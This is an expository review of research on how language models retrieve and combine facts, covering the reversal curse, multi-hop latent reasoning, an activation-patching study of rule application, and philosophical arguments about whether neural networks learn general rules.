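Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, also controlled the training text, to study how models use facts. They generated biographies of 100,000 imaginary people. One of them, Anya Briar Forger, was born in Princeton on October 2, 1996, studied communications at MIT and worked for Meta in Menlo Park. The researchers trained small models on all the biographies and on questions about half of the people, then tested them on questions about the other half. The training text therefore contained every fact in the test and examples of every type of question.

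Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, a companion paper in the same series, found that models could retrieve facts much better when the training text was varied. With one biography per person, they answered only 9.7 per cent of direct questions correctly. With five differently worded versions, each with its sentences in random order, they answered over 96.6 per cent. Even then, the models had trouble using what they could retrieve:

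| Task | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve a fact | When was Anya born? | Nearly always correct |
| Retrieve part of it | In what year was Anya born? | Often wrong, even when the full date was right |
| Classify by it | Was Anya born in an even month? | Failed unless the model first wrote the month |
| Compare by it | Is Anya's university better than Sabrina's? | Failed unless the model first wrote both universities |
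| Search by it | Who was born on October 2, 1996, in Princeton? | Almost never correct |

The models failed to tell whether a person was born in an even month, although they could give everyone's birth month with 100 per cent accuracy and had practised on 25,000 questions. On comparisons among 100 options, they did barely better than chance even after 2.5 million practice questions. Training on examples with written steps didn't help when the models later had to answer without writing the steps.

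The order of the training text may help explain the gap. In a date such as "October 2, 1996", the year comes last, and a model could often produce it only by writing the month and day first. When every biography named the employer before the employer's city, models could give the two in that order but not in reverse. They had apparently learned each fact partly as the continuation of a particular piece of text. Once a model writes the fact down, the fact becomes part of the prompt, and the model can use it like any other text it reads.

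The classification itself wasn't too hard for GPT-4, which could say whether the sum of two numbers up to 12 was even without writing the sum. But as late as May 2024, it still made mistakes about whether well-known people were born in odd or even years. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that this weakness may be inherent in generative language models and hard to remove by making them larger. They repeated their experiments with larger models and data on up to five million people, but newer results on combining facts count against so strong a conclusion.

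### Facts that work in only one direction

The failure to search by a fact became known as the reversal curse after *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023). In their main experiment, as described in *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), the researchers trained models on statements about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". When given the description and asked for the name, the models were no more likely to produce the right name than a random one.

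More text of the same kind doesn't solve the reversal curse. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to Zipf's law, the tendency for a few items to occur very often and most to occur rarely. The web may mention a rare fact in only one direction. Training on every text both forwards and backwards, while keeping names intact, greatly improved performance on reversed questions.

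The reversal curse also depends on the training method, so it isn't a property of all neural networks. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which learns by filling gaps in text, scored about 80 per cent on a reversal task, while Llama scored 0. Modified training raised Llama's score by about 70 points.

A model that can recall a fact in both directions doesn't necessarily store it as a single fact. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found that reversal worked only when training had made the model predict the name that the reversed question asks for. Their measurements of the network's internal state suggested that it stored the two directions separately.

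Something similar may happen with concepts. Defining a concept means going from a name to a description, whereas classifying an example means going from a description to a name. If a model learned the two directions separately, it could define a haiku well but recognize one badly. None of these experiments tested that, and the training text for a well-known concept usually contains both directions.

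### Combining two facts

Applying a rule often means using one fact to find another. To name the capital of Hamlet's country, a model has to get from Hamlet to Denmark and from Denmark to Copenhagen. Researchers call Denmark the bridge and each lookup a hop.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three small models on 20 such chains. Each model answered at least 19 of the 20 correctly on each hop alone, but only 11 to 14 when it had to combine the hops. A typical mistake was to answer with the bridge, "Denmark". Earlier work, which *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) summarizes, found that a network often retrieves the bridge but doesn't use it in its later layers.

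A model can answer correctly without combining two facts. For example, one of the 20 chains goes from the Eiffel Tower to France to Paris, but a model can link the tower to Paris directly. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) ruled out such shortcuts by training models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts. The models couldn't combine two invented facts without writing out the intermediate step, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. Whether a model can combine two facts therefore depends partly on how it learned them.

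Newer models do much better with real facts. Greenblatt, in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, asked questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. (He died at 86, so the answer is radon.) The models had to answer immediately and got the following percentages right:

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7 | 3.9 |
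| Claude Opus 4 | 31 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60 | 34 |

Always giving the most common answer would have scored less than 5 per cent. Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns its reasoning off, so Greenblatt counted a response as wrong if it included any reasoning. Some hidden reasoning could have escaped this check and inflated the score, but this is unlikely. All the models scored at or near chance on four-hop questions.

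*ImplicitHop* (October 2026) compared chaining facts from the prompt with chaining facts from memory. With reasoning turned off, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models followed chains of up to three facts at least 94 per cent of the time when the prompt supplied them. When the models had to recall the facts, they scored 37 to 64 per cent on two hops and no more than 12 per cent on four or more, even though they had learned every fact. This fits Allen-Zhu and Li's finding about writing a fact down first.

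Models can fail even when the prompt contains the information they need. On artificial networks of points and links, the same three models correctly named a point's neighbour 99 to 100 per cent of the time, but a point two links away only 9 to 40 per cent of the time. Twelve other models, with 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion weights, showed the same pattern.

Small experiments can miss an ability that appears only in larger models. *Physics of Language Models* (2026), a later part of the series, trained models of up to 8 billion weights on as many as a trillion tokens. All were almost perfect on a one-hop question about a birth year. On a two-hop version, only the largest reached about 50 per cent, and most were close to guessing.

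### Processing before an answer

Almost all language models are transformers, networks that pass each token through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer works on the results of the layer below, so in a model with *L* layers, an immediate answer can depend on at most *L* layers of processing in sequence. Each token the model writes goes back in at the bottom of the stack, so after *T* written tokens, the answer can depend on roughly *T* × *L* layers. A network with 60 layers that writes 200 tokens before answering can use up to about 12,000 layers in sequence instead of 60.

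*Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* (Kempt and Lavie, 2026) cites a theorem by Merrill and Sabharwal that a transformer with a chain of thought can solve a larger class of problems than one without. The theorem depends on standard assumptions about computational complexity. It describes what a transformer could do with suitable weights, which training may not find.

On this account, a two-hop question can fail because of where the network stores its facts. If "Denmark" is computed only in a late layer, the layers that store capitals may come too early to use it. Writing "Denmark" out solves this because the word then passes through all the layers, including those that store capitals.

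Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, tested networks that run through the same layers twice before answering. The second pass should allow a second lookup, but an ordinary looped network answered almost none of the new two-hop questions. Zhang and Chen then built Baton, a version that passes the bridge, or intermediate result, to the second loop in the form the network uses for an input word. Two of its three variants answered almost perfectly when trained to predict only the answers. The networks evidently needed the bridge in a form they could use, as well as a second pass.

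Language models, however, learn to predict every token, and under this training Baton's accuracy rose and then declined. It could still recall both facts, so the decline came from the second hop. The explanation has to include the training method as well as the number of layers.

Greenblatt's experiment provides further evidence that depth isn't the only limit. Placing the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 46 to 60 per cent on two hops and from 18 to 34 per cent on three. The added numbers contain no intermediate results, and they don't allow more steps in sequence, because each layer can still use only what lower layers have produced. They do give the network more positions at which to work in parallel, but this should have made no difference if depth were the only limit.

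Depth also can't easily explain the failure on even months, since that task needs only one lookup and one simple classification. A chain of thought didn't help Llama-3.3 with exchanged operators, as it should have if lack of processing were the whole problem.

It is hard to measure how much a chain of thought helps, because a model may write one even when told not to. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) told 29 open-weight models to show no working, but the models still answered at length a third of the time. The most accurate of the study's 36 models was a commercial one with its reasoning turned off. It scored 2.7 points higher with a chain of thought than when asked to answer directly, but 16.0 points higher than when the researchers forced it to answer immediately.

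### An if-then rule inside a network

*Test, then Route* (Thavarasa and Sukumar, August 2026) examined what happens inside a model when it applies a rule successfully. The prompt gave a rule (output "dog" if a number is greater than 5 and "cat" otherwise), eight worked examples, and then a new number. The model had to test the condition and choose the corresponding word.

The researchers used activation patching. They ran the model on two prompts, copied its internal state at one layer from one run to the other, and checked whether the answer changed. Suppose that the original prompt contains the number 8, so the condition is true and the answer is "dog". The copied state can come from three other prompts, two of which swap the words in the rule:

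| Source of the copied state | Condition | Its own answer | Result if the layer holds the condition | Result if the layer holds the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same rule, number 3 | false | cat | cat | cat |
| Swapped rule, number 8 | true | cat | dog | cat |
| Swapped rule, number 3 | false | dog | cat | dog |

The two prompts with the swapped rule show whether a layer holds the condition or the answer, because the two point to different words. In Gemma-3-4B, a Google model with 34 layers, the state at the end of the prompt carried the condition in layers 20 to 22. Copying that state from the swapped rule with a true condition did not change the answer, but copying it with a false condition changed it at least 97 per cent of the time. From layer 23, the pattern reversed, and the state carried the answer word.

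Thavarasa and Sukumar repeated the test with Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-8B and translated the prompts into five other languages. They found a separate stage for the condition in 17 of 18 combinations of model and language, and the remaining one narrowly missed a threshold they had set in advance. The same kind of stage appeared in Gemma-3-4B for other conditions, such as whether a letter is a vowel.

They did not find an equally general mechanism for choosing the word. In each model, they found a direction in the internal state that switched "dog" and "cat" perfectly, but it worked at most 1.3 per cent of the time on "fox" and "owl". In Gemma-3-4B, the direction still switched "dog" and "cat" when the rule was in Tamil or Chinese, so it depended on the answer words, not the language of the rule. A more general mechanism may exist in a form that their methods couldn't detect.

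These models carried out two of the four steps of application, matching the case to the rule and producing the answer, in separate stages. A model could therefore judge a condition correctly and still give the wrong word. But this experiment can't show how often that happens, because it covered only settings in which the models were at least 92.6 per cent accurate.

It is also not quite certain that the middle layers hold the truth of the condition rather than the number itself. One could check by copying the state from a prompt that asks whether 4 is greater than 3 into one that asks about numbers greater than 5. The model would then answer "dog" if the copied state held "true" and "cat" if it held "4". Thavarasa and Sukumar didn't run this test, but they found that the number's own position had stopped affecting the answer by layer 20.

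### Reinforcement learning and model size

Reinforcement learning on problems whose solutions can be checked gives a model practice at applying rules. It can strengthen the model's habit of writing down intermediate results that it can't otherwise use, and the problems can include cases that hardly ever appear on the web.

This training works best on skills that a model already has in an unreliable form. Suppose that a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt and the training algorithm samples 32 attempts. The chance of at least one success is

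1 − (1 − *p*)³².

If a model has an 8 per cent chance of reaching the right answer on each attempt, the chance that at least one of 32 independent attempts succeeds is 93 per cent. If the chance per attempt is one in 10,000, it is only 0.3 per cent. When every attempt fails, reinforcement learning that checks only the final answer has no correct attempt to reinforce. The check can also reward a model that reached the right answer by the wrong rule. No simple program can check whether someone took "reasonable care", so one would expect faster progress in mathematics and programming than in law. The results so far fit that pattern, but the tests also differ in length and grading. A better test would give one model the same recall and application questions before and after reinforcement learning.

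Size may affect whether a model can use a general instruction. In *From Execution to Capability* (July 2026), Dong, Zhao and Xu wrote procedures for avoiding common errors in scientific programming, such as mismatched array shapes. They added the same procedures to the prompts of two Qwen models, with 9 billion and 27 billion weights, and tested both models on 80 problems. The larger model solved 17 problems with the procedures and 12 without them. The smaller one solved 7 in both cases.

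The procedures must have contained something useful, since they helped the larger model. But a difference of five problems is small, and on one subset of the test the larger model got fewer individual steps right with the procedures than without them. The models also come from different Qwen generations, and Dong and colleagues acknowledge that comparing two models with different pretraining can't isolate the effect of size.

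They then had the larger model use the procedures to write solutions, and trained the smaller model on those solutions. Without seeing the procedures, the smaller model then solved 16 problems, up from 7. A comparison model, trained similarly on solutions written without the procedures, solved 11. Most of the gain was on problems used during development. On the 30 problems they had set aside, the smaller model went from one solved to three, and the comparison model reached two. Worked solutions may teach a small model what a general description can't, but the evidence from new problems is limited.

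Barman and colleagues found a clearer difference between models of the same family. They gave models 214 pairs of school problems, with both problems in a pair sharing the same structure. In one problem, Janet's hens lay 16 eggs, she eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each, so her income is (*a* − *b* − *c*)*d*. A model had to write such a formula for the first problem and then apply it to the second. Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B scored almost the same when they solved the second problem directly, at 91.6 and 90.2 per cent. When they had to use their own formulas, they scored 86.9 and 72.0 per cent.

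Even the larger model had trouble when the numbers became more extreme. It wrote the correct formula for 191 of the first problems. It correctly answered 181 of the matching problems with ordinary numbers, but only 90 with the most extreme ones. Newer models aren't always better either. In Greenblatt's test, Claude Opus 4 did better than its successor, Opus 4.5.

### Two arguments that networks lack rules

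Some researchers think these failures have a more basic cause than rare cases or too little processing. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) defends a 1988 argument by the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that human abilities come in related groups, so anyone who can understand "John saw Mary" can also understand "Mary saw John". They thought a system of symbols explains this, because it represents John, Mary and the relation of seeing as separate parts that it can rearrange. But they argued that nothing in a neural network's design requires it to represent those parts separately, so a network that has one ability isn't guaranteed to have the other. They concluded that neural networks don't explain why human thought is systematic.

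Goodale and Mascarenhas tested a network that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni had presented in 2023 as an answer to the challenge. The network translated invented words into rows of coloured discs. One word might mean a red disc, and another might mean "repeat the previous disc three times". They gave it 100 new strings, each with every assignment of colours to words. The network was always right on 51 of them, sometimes right on 24 and always wrong on 25. On one string, it was right 62 per cent of the time when the newly introduced colour was green and 16 per cent when it was yellow. Its training had included rules that produced two to eight discs, and it couldn't learn a rule that repeated a disc nine times, or even once.

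This is good evidence against the claim for that network, but the network was small, had a tiny vocabulary, and was trained for a single task. Goodale and Mascarenhas didn't give the new strings to people, although they expect people would do better. The weakest premise of the original argument is the one about networks, because training can produce separate parts that the design doesn't require. Thavarasa and Sukumar found such a part for the condition of a rule, but not for choosing an answer.

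Barman and colleagues rely instead on the philosopher Saul Kripke's interpretation of Ludwig Wittgenstein. Imagine someone who has never added a number as large as 57. All their past sums fit ordinary addition, but they also fit an operation called "quus":

*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y* if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise.

A person asked for 68 + 57 says 125. Kripke's sceptic asks what in that person's past use of "plus" makes 125 correct rather than 5. Barman and colleagues apply this question to language models. A model learns from a finite record of how people use words. Any finite record fits infinitely many rules, so the record alone can't determine which rule the model should follow in new cases. They conclude that a high score on any finite test doesn't prove that a model has learned the general rule.

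That much follows, but Barman and colleagues also argue that we shouldn't expect models to have learned such rules. This is the weakest step, because a model could have learned ordinary addition even if no finite test can prove it. The same doubt applies to people, who have also met only finitely many sums. Kripke answered that a community keeps correcting its members. Barman and colleagues reply that a model taking a test is checked only against a fixed record of past judgments. But reinforcement learning corrects a model many times before the test, so the contrast with people is less sharp.

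They also point to small models that add well up to the length of their training examples but fail abruptly beyond it, and to the failure of scanning instructions on long sequences. These results are evidence about those models and could have come out differently, whereas Kripke's argument would apply even to a model that never made a mistake.

### Two arguments from what models can do

In 2021, Emily Bender and colleagues described language models as "stochastic parrots", which recombine word patterns from their training without regard to meaning. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) tested a strong version of this view with invented languages, which they described in plain English without giving examples. They argue that familiar word patterns make the correct output very unlikely, but models still produce it or come close, so the models must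 represent something of what the instructions mean.

One test asked GPT-4o to write stories and counted letter pairs that are rare in English. The first prompt didn't mention the pairs, the second listed them but asked for normal English, and the third asked for a story in a language made from them. In the typical output, the rare pairs made up 0, 0.2 and 56.6 per cent of all letter pairs, respectively. Seeing the list can't alone explain the last figure, since GPT-4o rarely used the pairs when told to write English. But using letter pairs from a list doesn't require much understanding of a language.

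In one translation task, the ending "-qw" marks the past tense in one invented system and the future in another, so a model that copies the ending gets the tense wrong. A reasoning version of Qwen still sometimes matched the answer key exactly. Another translation task used mainly numbers and punctuation marks and had about 17 rules. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Qwen's median score was 0.65, GPT-4o's was 0.06, and two open models scored 0. One would expect this drop if models depend heavily on familiar forms.

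Zimmerman and colleagues claim only that some models can sometimes follow the meaning of such instructions, and a few successes are enough to support that claim. Their weakest premise is that familiar patterns couldn't have produced those successes. Training data contains many descriptions of grammar, codes and translation exercises, and the skills models learn from them could be counted as patterns too. The study refutes the view that models use only superficial patterns, but it doesn't establish how reliably they apply rules.

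Kempt and Lavie argue that the way a model reaches an answer needn't resemble human thought. They define reasoning as the ability to solve problems or produce new information through one's own intellectual capacities, which they say can be a matter of behaviour alone. Reasoning models solve problems by imitating a person thinking aloud and using what they have written to correct themselves. Kempt and Lavie conclude that this imitation is a form of reasoning, much as people often use a method successfully without understanding why it works. They accept that it is brittle and lacks common sense, and that one wrong step can spoil everything after it.

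Their definition is the weakest premise because most of their argument depends on it. Goodale and Mascarenhas would reject it, since they want to know what kind of system produces the behaviour. Kempt and Lavie also concede too much when they describe language models as incapable of valid deduction, because the computer-checked proofs that models produced in 2026 are valid, however the models found them.
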